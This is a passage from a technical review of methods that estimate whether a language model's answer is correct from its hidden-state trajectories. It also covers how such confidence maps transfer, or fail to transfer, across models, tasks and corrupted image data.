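In a real model, the ratio can be low even if the path never doubles back, because directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are often nearly at right angles. If 32 updates had equal length and were all at right angles, the ratio would be 1/√32, or about 0.18. A path is therefore unusually straight or crooked only in comparison with other paths through the same model.

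### Eleven features in four groups

An early version of this idea, *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024), averages the size and the angle of the changes between layers. It divides each by the overall change from the first layer to the last, so that a path doesn't get a high score merely because its ends are far apart. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses similar ratios but keeps a separate value for each layer, and feeds them to a small neural network that flags factual errors in medical reasoning.

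Eusebi and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, use eleven features. Their path is the running total of the vectors that the MLPs add at the answer position. The features fall into four groups:

- the size of the updates at each depth, including the share of the path length covered so far;
- changes of direction, such as the cosine of the angle between one update and the next;
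- alignment with the endpoint, meaning whether the running total or the latest update already points the way the path will end;
- net displacement divided by path length, as in the example above.

All eleven are ratios or angles, so, unlike raw distances, they do not depend on the scale of a layer's outputs.

A logistic regression then uses the path features at each layer, the maximum softmax probability, and the product of that probability with each path feature to predict whether the answer is wrong. Because of the products, a late change of direction, for example, can count for more when the model is confident. A penalty on the size of the coefficients makes the regression sparse by setting many of them to exactly zero. A 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about 350 path values per answer, while the full hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B at the same position contain about 131,000 numbers.

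### How well path features rank answers

Eusebi and colleagues tested nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice datasets of 10,000 questions each. MMLU tests general knowledge, CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of a text. In HaluDial and HaluSum, the model must pick the dialogue response or summary that contains no invented content. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each of the 45 combinations of model and dataset.

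The main measure was AURC, which is the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all possible fractions of answers kept. The full method had a lower AURC than the maximum softmax probability in 41 of the 45 settings, and path features alone did in 35. The table gives five examples in per cent. Its last column gives results for a less restricted classifier trained on the full hidden states of every layer.

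| Model and dataset | Softmax probability | Path features | Both | Full hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 42.2 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CosmosQA | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HaluSum | 25.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.7 |

The four failures were by 0.2 points or less, and three of them were on CosmosQA, where the softmax probability already ranked answers well. From the published figures, the median improvement was about 11 points on HaluSum and HaluDial but only about 1 point on the other three datasets.

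Comparing answers of similar confidence gives better evidence that the path contains information the output lacks. Eusebi and colleagues grouped answers by maximum softmax probability and computed AUROC within each group. Outside the most confident group, the softmax probability scored only about 0.5 to 0.6, as expected, since it hardly varies within a group. The regression scored higher in nearly every group, and most of that advantage must have come from the path because the softmax probability could contribute so little.

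For example, Qwen2.5-14B answered two MMLU questions with a softmax probability of about 0.97 each, but got one right and one wrong. The wrong answer's path already pointed towards its endpoint in the first third of the network and was unusually straight in the second half. It also moved more in the later layers, while the right answer's path moved more in the early layers.

Straight paths don't always indicate wrong answers, since on HaluSum the same model's regression associated straighter paths with correct answers. It also associated a large late update with errors. Eusebi and colleagues describe errors on HaluSum as an early commitment to the endpoint that a late update then disrupts, but their reported coefficients give a lower error probability to paths that already point towards the endpoint halfway through the network. Individual coefficients are weak evidence about how errors arise,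 because many of the features are correlated and a sparse regression can keep one and drop another for little reason.

### What the full hidden states add

Path features discard most of what the hidden states contain, and on some tasks this was costly. The classifier trained on the full hidden states was more than 2 points better in 15 of the 45 settings. These included all nine models on HaluSum and five on HaluDial. Elsewhere the path features usually did about as well, and sometimes better, perhaps because a classifier with so many inputs can overfit. (Eusebi and colleagues call this classifier a "ceiling", but it isn't a true upper limit.)

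The size of the gap on HaluSum may be misleading. HaluSum and HaluDial come from HaluEval, a collection that *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) left out of its tests because always choosing the shortest answer was right 95.9% of the time. If the same shortcut works on HaluSum, a classifier could predict most errors by recognising from the hidden states that the model had picked a longer option. The path features might also pick up some of this information about length, which would help explain why their largest gains were on these two datasets. A baseline that included the length of each option would test this.

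Length has mattered in other tests of hidden states. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.687 for three length features and 0.569 for three confidence features. The six features together reached 0.731, and adding hidden states raised this to 0.797, so the hidden states contained information beyond length.

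### Position as well as movement

An answer's path consists of positions and movements, and the movements don't obviously matter more. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple measures of movement, such as speed (the size of each update), curvature and total path length, could pick the right answer from several candidates. Speed did best, but no measure was reliable across datasets. For Qwen2.5-14B, none was nearly as accurate as choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability.

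They then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order, on the vectors of change from each layer to the next. Unlike speed or curvature, these vectors keep the direction of the change in representation space. Subtracting one layer's state from the next should also remove information that stays the same across layers, such as which words the answer contains, and so make it harder for the network to learn superficial cues.

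The subtraction did not always help. When the network was trained on ARC-Challenge and then chose answers in other datasets, it was right 79.3% of the time with changes and 83.6% with the original states. When it was trained on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it was right 76.8% of the time with changes and 69.9% with the original states.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* explains why subtracting one state from another can hurt performance. The difference omits the starting position, and the same movement may mean different things in different parts of representation space. On ARC-Challenge, a linear classifier on a single state from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer 68.6% of the time, versus 62.2% for a network given only the changes between states. A system that combined the changes with limited information about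 position reached 74.2%. All these results concern choosing among supplied candidates, so they don't provide a confidence for a single answer.

### Are the outputs calibrated?

Eusebi and colleagues report their main results in AURC and AUROC, which measure ranking rather than calibration, although their paper's title refers to calibrated uncertainty. The gains grow with the AURC of the softmax probability, which the abstract describes as "miscalibration". Part of that relationship is automatic, because a method can't reduce an AURC of 3.8% by 10 percentage points.

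The training procedure makes the outputs unsuitable as probabilities in any case. Eusebi and colleagues give right and wrong answers equal total weight when they fit the regression, so it learns as if half of all answers were wrong. Let π be the real share of wrong answers and q the regression's output. In the ideal case, the real error probability p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × π/(1 − π).

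Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to an error probability of 0.10, and an output of 0.8 corresponds to 0.31. If the path features carried no information, every output would be 0.5, and reading that as an error probability would overstate the true rate by 40 percentage points.

Platt scaling on a separate calibration set could correct this, because the adjustment only shifts log(q/(1 − q)) by a constant. Temperature scaling has no constant term, so it could not. The penalty on the coefficients also tends to pull the outputs towards 0.5, which Platt scaling can correct by fitting a slope. Neither correction would change the order of the answers, so the gains in AURC would remain.

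The map would probably need refitting for each dataset, and the regression might too. When Eusebi and colleagues trained on all datasets but one and tested on the one left out, the method beat the softmax probability in only some settings. They describe these experiments as preliminary and say that finding features that transfer between datasets is an open problem.

### Predicting each layer from the one before

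*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) reports ECE. Its geometric signal is how well a linear map uses the state at one layer to predict how each coordinate changes by the next layer. The method fits one set of maps to questions the language model answered correctly and another to questions it answered wrongly. For a new answer, it compares how probable each change is under the two sets.

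Suppose the "correct" map predicts a change of 0.2 in some coordinate and the "wrong" map predicts 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the real change is 0.2, the log ratio of the two densities is (0.2 − 1.0)²/2 = 0.32, which is slight evidence that the answer is correct. A sparse logistic regression combines the 100 most informative of these comparisons, and a second regression adds the maximum softmax probability.

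The tests used about 14,000 MMLU questions. The AUROC columns combine both geometric scores with the softmax probability. The ECE columns give values after isotonic regression and use the layer maps on their own.

| Model | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, hidden states | AUROC, layer maps | ECE, softmax | ECE, layer maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
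| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.021 | 0.025 |

The layer maps barely improved on a regression that used the hidden states directly. A simpler version, which ignored the earlier state and compared each change between layers with the average changes for right and wrong answers, did equally well. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores from the layer maps and the hidden states had a correlation of about 0.97. Modelling the step from one layer to the next therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the information already in the hidden states.

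Before isotonic regression, the softmax probability had an ECE between 0.093 and 0.258. The layer maps had an ECE of about 0.03, but a regression had already fitted their scores to right and wrong answers. After isotonic regression, the softmax probability had the lowest ECE of all the methods for three of the four models. The remaining differences are too small to matter, because even a perfectly calibrated score would have an expected ECE of about 0.02 with ten equal-size bins and about 2,800 questions per test fold.

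For Qwen3-8B, the recalibrated softmax probability had the best ECE in the table, 0.013, but ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 65% of the time. Using the hidden states raised this to 83%.

### Using the path to decide when to abstain

Xu and colleagues apply path features to free-text responses, where the aim is for the model to answer only when it is likely to be right. They measure three things after each attention and MLP step: how much the MLP contributed to the state, how far the state rotated, and how closely it points in the average direction for right or wrong responses. The third describes the state's position rather than its movement. Rotation matters because multiplying the final state by a positive number leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so the top-ranked token can change only if the state's direction does.

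A model with 32 layers has 252 such values for each token. Xu and colleagues reduce them to two Mahalanobis distances, one from the tokens of correct responses and one from those of incorrect responses. They use XGBoost to combine these distances with the token's original probability, then average the results over the tokens to score the response. They use conformal prediction to choose a score threshold at which the model answers a preset share of questions.

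Xu and colleagues tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets. For Gemma-3-4B, the new score had the highest AUROC on all six, though its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.16 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to 0.01 on CommonsenseQA. Fitting XGBoost to the alternative scores as well did not generally improve them, so the extra fitting step alone doesn't explain the lead. But they did not compare their method with a classifier trained on the full hidden states, the baseline that nearly matched the layer maps.

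They call the XGBoost step "calibration" but report no ECE. Their main result is that 75% of the given answers were correct on average. This figure depends on ranking, as a calculation with Bayes' rule shows. If 60% of all responses are correct, the model answers half of the questions, and the threshold keeps 75% of the correct responses, then 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90% of the given answers are correct. (The guarantee that Xu and colleagues derive from this rule uses the accuracy observed on the calibration set as if it were the true accuracy, so it is only approximate when that set is small.)

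Like coverage, this 90% applies to a group and is not a confidence for each response. A response just inside the threshold might have only a 70% chance of being right.

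## When does calibration carry over to another model or to new data?

Every fitted map described so far comes from labelled answers by one model on one kind of data. A claim that such a method "generalises" could mean any of the following:

- The recipe works on other models, as long as someone refits every part of it for each one.
- A map fitted on one model gives calibrated probabilities on another model without refitting.
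- A map fitted on one set of data stays calibrated on different data from the same task or a new one, with the model unchanged.

Choi and Weber tested their method only by refitting it to each of their three language models, with new hyperplanes and new regressions each time. Their low ECEs therefore don't show whether a map fitted on Gemma would stay calibrated on Mistral.

Three other studies keep the model fixed and change the data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues) applies a hyperplane trained on one task to other tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) adds clouds, noise and blur to satellite and aerial images. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) uses distance from the training data to adjust a classifier's probabilities on corrupted images. None of the four studies applies one model's fitted map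 to another model, and there are good reasons to expect that doing so would fail.

### Why raw distances do not transfer

A hyperplane for Qwen2.5-7B can't be used on Llama 2 7B, because it has 3,584 weights, one for each number in Qwen's hidden state, and Llama's hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Similarly, Choi and Weber's second regression can't be moved from Gemma to Mistral, because it takes one distance from each of Gemma's 42 layers and Mistral has only 32.

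Even if two networks' hidden states had the same size, a hyperplane from one might not carry over to the other, because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. Swapping two coordinates of a hidden state, along with all the weights that read or write them, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the swap can move the hidden state to the other side of a fixed hyperplane. For example, the hyperplane through the origin with weights (1, −1) has (3, 1) on one side and (1, 3) on the other. There is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random starting weights to have their coordinates in the same order.

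A distance is a single number, so a curve such as σ(a + bd) can at least be applied to another model's distances once that model has its own centres or hyperplanes. Normalisation can then remove differences in scale, for example by subtracting the average distance over a reference set and dividing by the standard deviation. Rotating, reordering or rescaling the coordinates doesn't change Mahalanobis distance if the means and covariance come from the new model. Dividing the squared Mahalanobis distance by the number of dimensions also makes its average about 1 for familiar inputs in both models.

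Normalising distances does not ensure that the same distance corresponds to the same accuracy in both models. Suppose the first model's accuracy at a standardised distance s is σ(1.4 − s), which is 0.80 at s = 0 and 0.60 at s = 1, while the second model is right half the time at every distance. The second model's standardised distances can have exactly the same mean and spread as the first's, so the first model's curve would still give 0.80 and 0.60, and detecting the error would require labelled predictions from the second model.

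The choice of reference set also matters. Suppose clear photographs have an average distance of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and foggy ones average 16. A typical foggy photograph is 3 standard deviations above the average for clear photographs but 0 from the average for foggy ones, so using foggy photographs as the reference set hides the change.

Even though output probabilities run from 0 to 1 in every model, different models need different corrections. All six open models in *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* were overconfident in their output probabilities, but a temperature fitted on the best calibrated, Llama-3.1-8B, would probably be too low for the worst, Gemma-2-2B. Several of the models were underconfident when they stated their confidence on a five-point scale, so a correction for one kind of confidence could worsen the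 calibration of the other.

### The same layer, pooling and prompt

Neither a layer's number nor its relative depth identifies the matching layer in another model. Choi and Weber's classifiers separated emotions best at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma, about halfway through the network, and at layer 27 of 32 in Mistral, 84% of the way through.

The classes also have to be separable at the chosen layer, because a distance from a hyperplane that hardly separates its classes is mostly noise. The average accuracy of the pairwise classifiers was above 0.9 across Gemma's layers, while in Mistral it ranged from about 0.55, barely above chance, to 0.89. Mistral's distances still detected errors at least as well as Gemma's, so the classes don't have to be separable at every layer. The second regression can give the poor layers little weight.

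Pooling, which turns many token vectors into one, makes the result depend on the prompt. Choi and Weber average over the whole prompt, including the instructions and the list of emotions. If a comment has 20 tokens and the prompt has 120, the comment supplies a sixth of the average. Adding 100 tokens of instructions would reduce its share to an eleventh and change every pooled vector, even with the same comment and model.

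Numerical precision can also matter. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) re-examines an earlier comparison of nine models in which the two largest ran at 8-bit precision and the others at 16-bit. Precision, the method for extracting emotion vectors and the settings within that method each changed the measured geometry, and the effects differed between models. The study is about emotion vectors, not confidence, but it is a reason to recheck a fitted map after compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware.

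### Enough right and wrong answers

Fitting a map from distance to correctness requires many right and many wrong answers. If a model is right 98% of the time, 400 labelled answers contain only about eight errors, and the fitted slope depends heavily on those eight. Getting 100 errors would take about 5,000 labelled answers.

Choi and Weber had the opposite problem, because their models were usually wrong. They kept an emotion only if the model had correctly assigned it to at least 100 comments, which left 20 of the 28 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. They also tried Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, but dropped both because neither gave enough correct answers for the later steps.

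Choi and Weber tried five models and dropped two that supplied too few training examples. This was reasonable, since a hyperplane fitted to a handful of examples would be unreliable. The method worked on all three remaining models, but this only supports the claim for models that are good enough at naming emotions to supply the training examples. It doesn't show whether distance from the hyperplane predicts errors in weaker models, where errors are more common and a warning would be more useful.

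Three successes are also a small sample. If the method failed on half of all qualifying models, it would still work on all three about one time in eight. Choi and Weber say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond the models they tested.

The amount of training data can also change which model looks best calibrated. Lehmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a representation. They then cut the training data from 75% of what was available to 1% and compared the rankings before and after using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Kendall's τ was 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.28 for ECE.

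### When the base rate changes

A map can fail on new data even if distance is exactly as informative as before, because the share of correct answers can change. In Choi and Weber's data for the second Gemma regression, 30.6% of the answers are correct, compared with 19.4% on the original task.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to the fitted probabilities. The odds that an answer is correct, p/(1 − p), are the product of two factors: how much more common the observed distances are among correct answers than among wrong ones, and the overall ratio of correct to wrong answers. If only the share of correct answers changes, from π to π′, the first factor stays the same and

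new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

For Gemma the multiplier is (0.194/0.806) / (0.306/0.694), or about 0.55. A stated probability of 0.80 has odds of 4. Multiplying by 0.55 gives odds of about 2.2, which is a probability of about 0.69.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 cases with a stated probability of 0.80, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. If the ratio of correct to wrong answers falls to 0.55 times its original value, about 44 correct answers remain for every 20 wrong ones, so the proportion correct is 44/64, or about 0.69.

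| Stated probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the base-rate correction | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The correction changes only the constant in a logistic regression, by log 0.55 or about −0.6.

Leaving it out could cost much more than the ECE of 0.011 that Choi and Weber report for Gemma. For a map that is calibrated at the old base rate, average confidence would exceed accuracy by

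(π − π′)(1 − Δ),

where Δ is how much higher the average confidence is for correct answers than for wrong ones. If Δ is 0.3, the excess is 0.112 × 0.7, or about 0.08. Every stated probability is too high in this case, so nothing cancels and the ECE is also about 0.08.

The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate, the share of answers that are correct. With 400 labelled answers, the standard error for a share near 19% is about 2 percentage points. Shifting the share by that much in either direction gives a corrected value between 0.66 and 0.71 for a confidence of 0.80. If nothing but the share has changed, it can also be estimated without labels. Suppose average confidence is 0.51 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, and the average over new, unlabelled comments is 0.27. The share of correct answers is then about (0.27 − 0.21)/(0.51 − 0.21), or 20%.

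For Gemma, the share is probably not the only difference. Choi and Weber left out the emotions that the model rarely gets right, and errors on those emotions may lie at different distances. The figure of 0.69 therefore reflects only the effect of the base rate, and checking its accuracy would require labelled comments from the full task.

### A hyperplane on a different task

When the task changes, the score may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and the map from score to probability may no longer be accurate. Azizian and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B on seven datasets. Three contain general factual questions (including TriviaQA, which they count as reading comprehension), one contains questions about a supplied passage, one covers biology and two cover mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end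 of the answer to predict whether the answer was right. They then applied each classifier to the other six datasets.

The classifiers transferred reasonably well among the factual datasets but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. The pattern was similar across all three models, two token positions and two layers, so an unlucky choice of layer doesn't explain the poor transfer.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to geometry. They measured the cosine similarity between the classifiers' weight vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, and the best transfer was between two factual datasets with a similarity above 0.7. Across pairs, similarity and transfer success had a correlation of 0.59.

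"Orthogonal" overstates some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The cosine can also understate how similar two classifiers are. For example, if two coordinates of the hidden state are always equal, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles but give every answer the same score. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer, and it doesn't establish that the angle is the cause.

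*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares correctness directions for science questions (ARC-Challenge), biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models, and finds some transfer between tasks even though the directions differ. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value. Yet using the ARC-Challenge direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points for a Gemma model, 8.6 for a Llama model and 4.8 for a Qwen model, compared with choosing by probability. In other combinations, using another task's direction made the choices worse. A small cosine is therefore a warning sign, but testing the classifier on the new task is more reliable.

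Azizian and colleagues found that training on more tasks did not solve the problem of poor transfer to a new one. A classifier trained on six datasets did much worse on a seventh than one trained on the seventh. The best combination of the six separate directions also did much worse, even though they chose the combination using labels from the seventh. A system with 16 small neural networks did no better than a single linear classifier.

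They also tried conformal prediction, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. The table gives averages over tasks and the 80th percentile, which the worst fifth of cases exceeded.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, designed for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

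The ordinary conformal threshold met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task version was much safer, but it rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

The study reports ranking and error rates but not ECE. Its results still limit what recalibration could achieve, because no fitted map can make up for a score that ranks answers poorly. Eusebi and colleagues' path features may have the same weakness, since they beat the softmax probability in only some of their tests on unseen datasets.

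### Clouds, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether a calibration map fitted on clean data still works when the task stays the same but the images are degraded. They used four sets of satellite and aerial images and added artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. Of the 16 encoders, eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline built from random filters. Confidence was the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier, so the study doesn't test a geometric score.

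On clean images, the satellite and photograph encoders had similar accuracy (85% and 84%) and calibration (average ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038). With clouds at the middle level, the average ECE rose to 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the photograph encoders. Average accuracy over all encoders fell to 34%, while confidence fell much less.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, did not help. The average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. Most of the fitted temperatures were presumably close to 1, since there was little error to correct on clean images. For one encoder, Swin-Tiny, temperature scaling raised the ECE under clouds from 0.09 to about 0.16, probably because the encoder was underconfident on clean images. Correcting this would have raised its confidence on all images, including cloudy ones, where it needed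 to be lower.

Good calibration on clean images also didn't predict good calibration on cloudy ones. Kendall's τ between the two ECE rankings was only 0.07.

Lehmann and colleagues measured how much the representations changed using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the arrangement of a set of points before and after a change. CKA is 1 if the arrangement stays the same apart from rotation and overall scale. Average CKA was about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the photograph encoders, so the satellite encoders' representations changed less, even though this was the group whose calibration got worse.

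The same relationship held across individual encoders. In all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, encoders with a higher CKA tended to have a larger increase in ECE. The median rank correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 correlations were statistically significant. This makes sense if the classifier lowers its confidence only when the representation moves.

This does not prove a cause. The same 15 encoders appear in every combination, so the 15 results are not independent. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a high CKA of 0.79 but made the fewest confident errors on images whose representations had moved a lot.

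The finding is still a warning for distance-based confidence, because a corruption that ruins accuracy without moving the representation cannot increase any distance. But CKA can't show whether this happened. It stays the same when all the points shift by the same amount, and such a shift could move them away from the clean class centres. Measuring distance from the clean training data would answer the question, but Lehmann and colleagues leave this to future work.

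A Gaussian-process output layer on the same representations roughly halved the average overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

### Falling back when an input is far away

TrustMix is a hybrid method that addresses this failure directly. It measures the Mahalanobis distance D from an input's representation to the average of the training data, ignoring class labels, and averages it over several layers. A small neural network then turns D into a trust weight t between 0 and 1. Ziomek and colleagues restrict this network so that t never rises with distance and approaches 0 as D grows without limit. The adjusted logit for class k is

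t × (αz_k + β) + (1 − t) × m_k,

where z_k is the original logit, m_k is that class's average logit over the training data, and α and β are fitted numbers. The method also estimates how uncertain each logit is and shrinks the uncertain ones before the softmax.

If α = 1, β = 0 and every average logit is 1, the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1 has a confidence, without the shrinking step, of 0.84 at t = 1, 0.63 at t = 0.5 and 0.39 at t = 0.1. Confidence approaches 1/3 as t approaches 0. Density-Aware Calibration also lowers confidence as distance increases, but its temperature has an upper limit. TrustMix has no such limit, though its trust weight can fall only if the representation moves.

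Ziomek and colleagues fitted all the methods on clean validation images and tested them on images with the highest level of corruption. The table gives the ECE on those images in per cent, averaged over three runs, for five of the six combinations of dataset and network.

| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Density-Aware Calibration | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 25.3 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 16.4 |
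| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 28.8 | 22.5 | 27.3 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 33.2 | 18.5 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 4.0 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 2.1 |

TrustMix clearly beat Density-Aware Calibration on ImageNet. The CIFAR differences are less certain, because the reported 95% intervals use a multiplier of 1.96, which is too small for three runs. The usual correction for a small sample would make each interval about 2.2 times as wide. The ImageNet runs all use the same pretrained network and differ only in how they split the images, so they don't show how much the results would vary between networks.

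With ResNet152, the uncalibrated network had a lower ECE under corruption (4.0%) than TrustMix (6.9%), although Ziomek and colleagues say that TrustMix had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, in every setting. On clean images, the uncalibrated network's ECE was 13.2%, compared with 1.7% for TrustMix. The network was probably underconfident on clean images, like the ImageNet models that Hekler and colleagues tested, and corruption then reduced its accuracy until it roughly matched its confidence. That match can't be relied on under a different kind of corruption.

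On corrupted ImageNet images, TrustMix had a slightly worse log loss than Density-Aware Calibration (3.67 versus 3.51 with ResNet152, and 3.28 versus 3.24 with ViT-B/16). So TrustMix's confidence in the top class matched its accuracy better, but its class probabilities as a whole were no better. On clean images, TrustMix had the lower log loss with both networks.

Part of the improvement doesn't depend on distances in representation space. A flexible map that uses only the logits had an ECE of 3.9% on corrupted images with ViT-B/16, much closer to TrustMix than to Density-Aware Calibration. Ziomek and colleagues also replaced the Mahalanobis distance with a score computed from the logits, which is high when all the logits are low. The ECE barely changed with ViT-B/16 (2.3% instead of 2.1%) but rose from 6.9% to 10.3% with ResNet152. The representations therefore seem to have helped ResNet152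 but not ViT-B/16.

A map fitted only on clean images can learn to assign lower confidence to distant inputs because some clean images are already unusual. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant validation examples, results on shifted data were typically much worse than when they removed the same number at random. Removing unusual examples from a calibration set could therefore make it worse preparation for new conditions than keeping them.

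### How to test a claim of transfer

A good test would change one thing at a time, starting from a system with a known record on its original model and data. The researchers should fix the rule for choosing a layer, the pooling, the prompt and the numerical precision in advance. They would then run three comparisons:

1. A new model on the original task. They should report every model they tried, including any with too few right or wrong answers.
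2. A new task with the original model, ideally one similar task and one very different one.
3. Shifted data for the original task and model, at several levels of severity.

Each comparison would test several versions of the system on the same cases, with each version refitted a little more than the last using labelled examples from the new setting.

| Parts refitted | What refitting can repair |
|---|---|
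| None | Nothing, so this version tests the frozen map |
| The constant in the map | A new base rate |
| The constant and the slope | A new scale, or a weaker link between distance and errors |
| The map and the centres or hyperplanes | A change in where right and wrong answers lie |

For a new model, every version needs that model's own centres or hyperplanes, and the frozen map would use standardised distances. If changing the constant is enough to restore performance, the base rate was probably the problem. If only the last version restores it, the old direction did not transfer. The maximum softmax probability should go through the same steps.

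The cases used for refitting must be separate from those used for testing, and all the cases from one comment or photograph must be on the same side of the split. For each version, the researchers would report accuracy, AUROC, ECE and a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss. They should also give the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated system would get by chance on the same test set.

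Resampling the test cases gives an interval for the difference in proper score between two versions, which is more precise than comparing two separate intervals. But this interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test cases. A claim about models in general needs results from many models, even if one model has given 10,000 answers.
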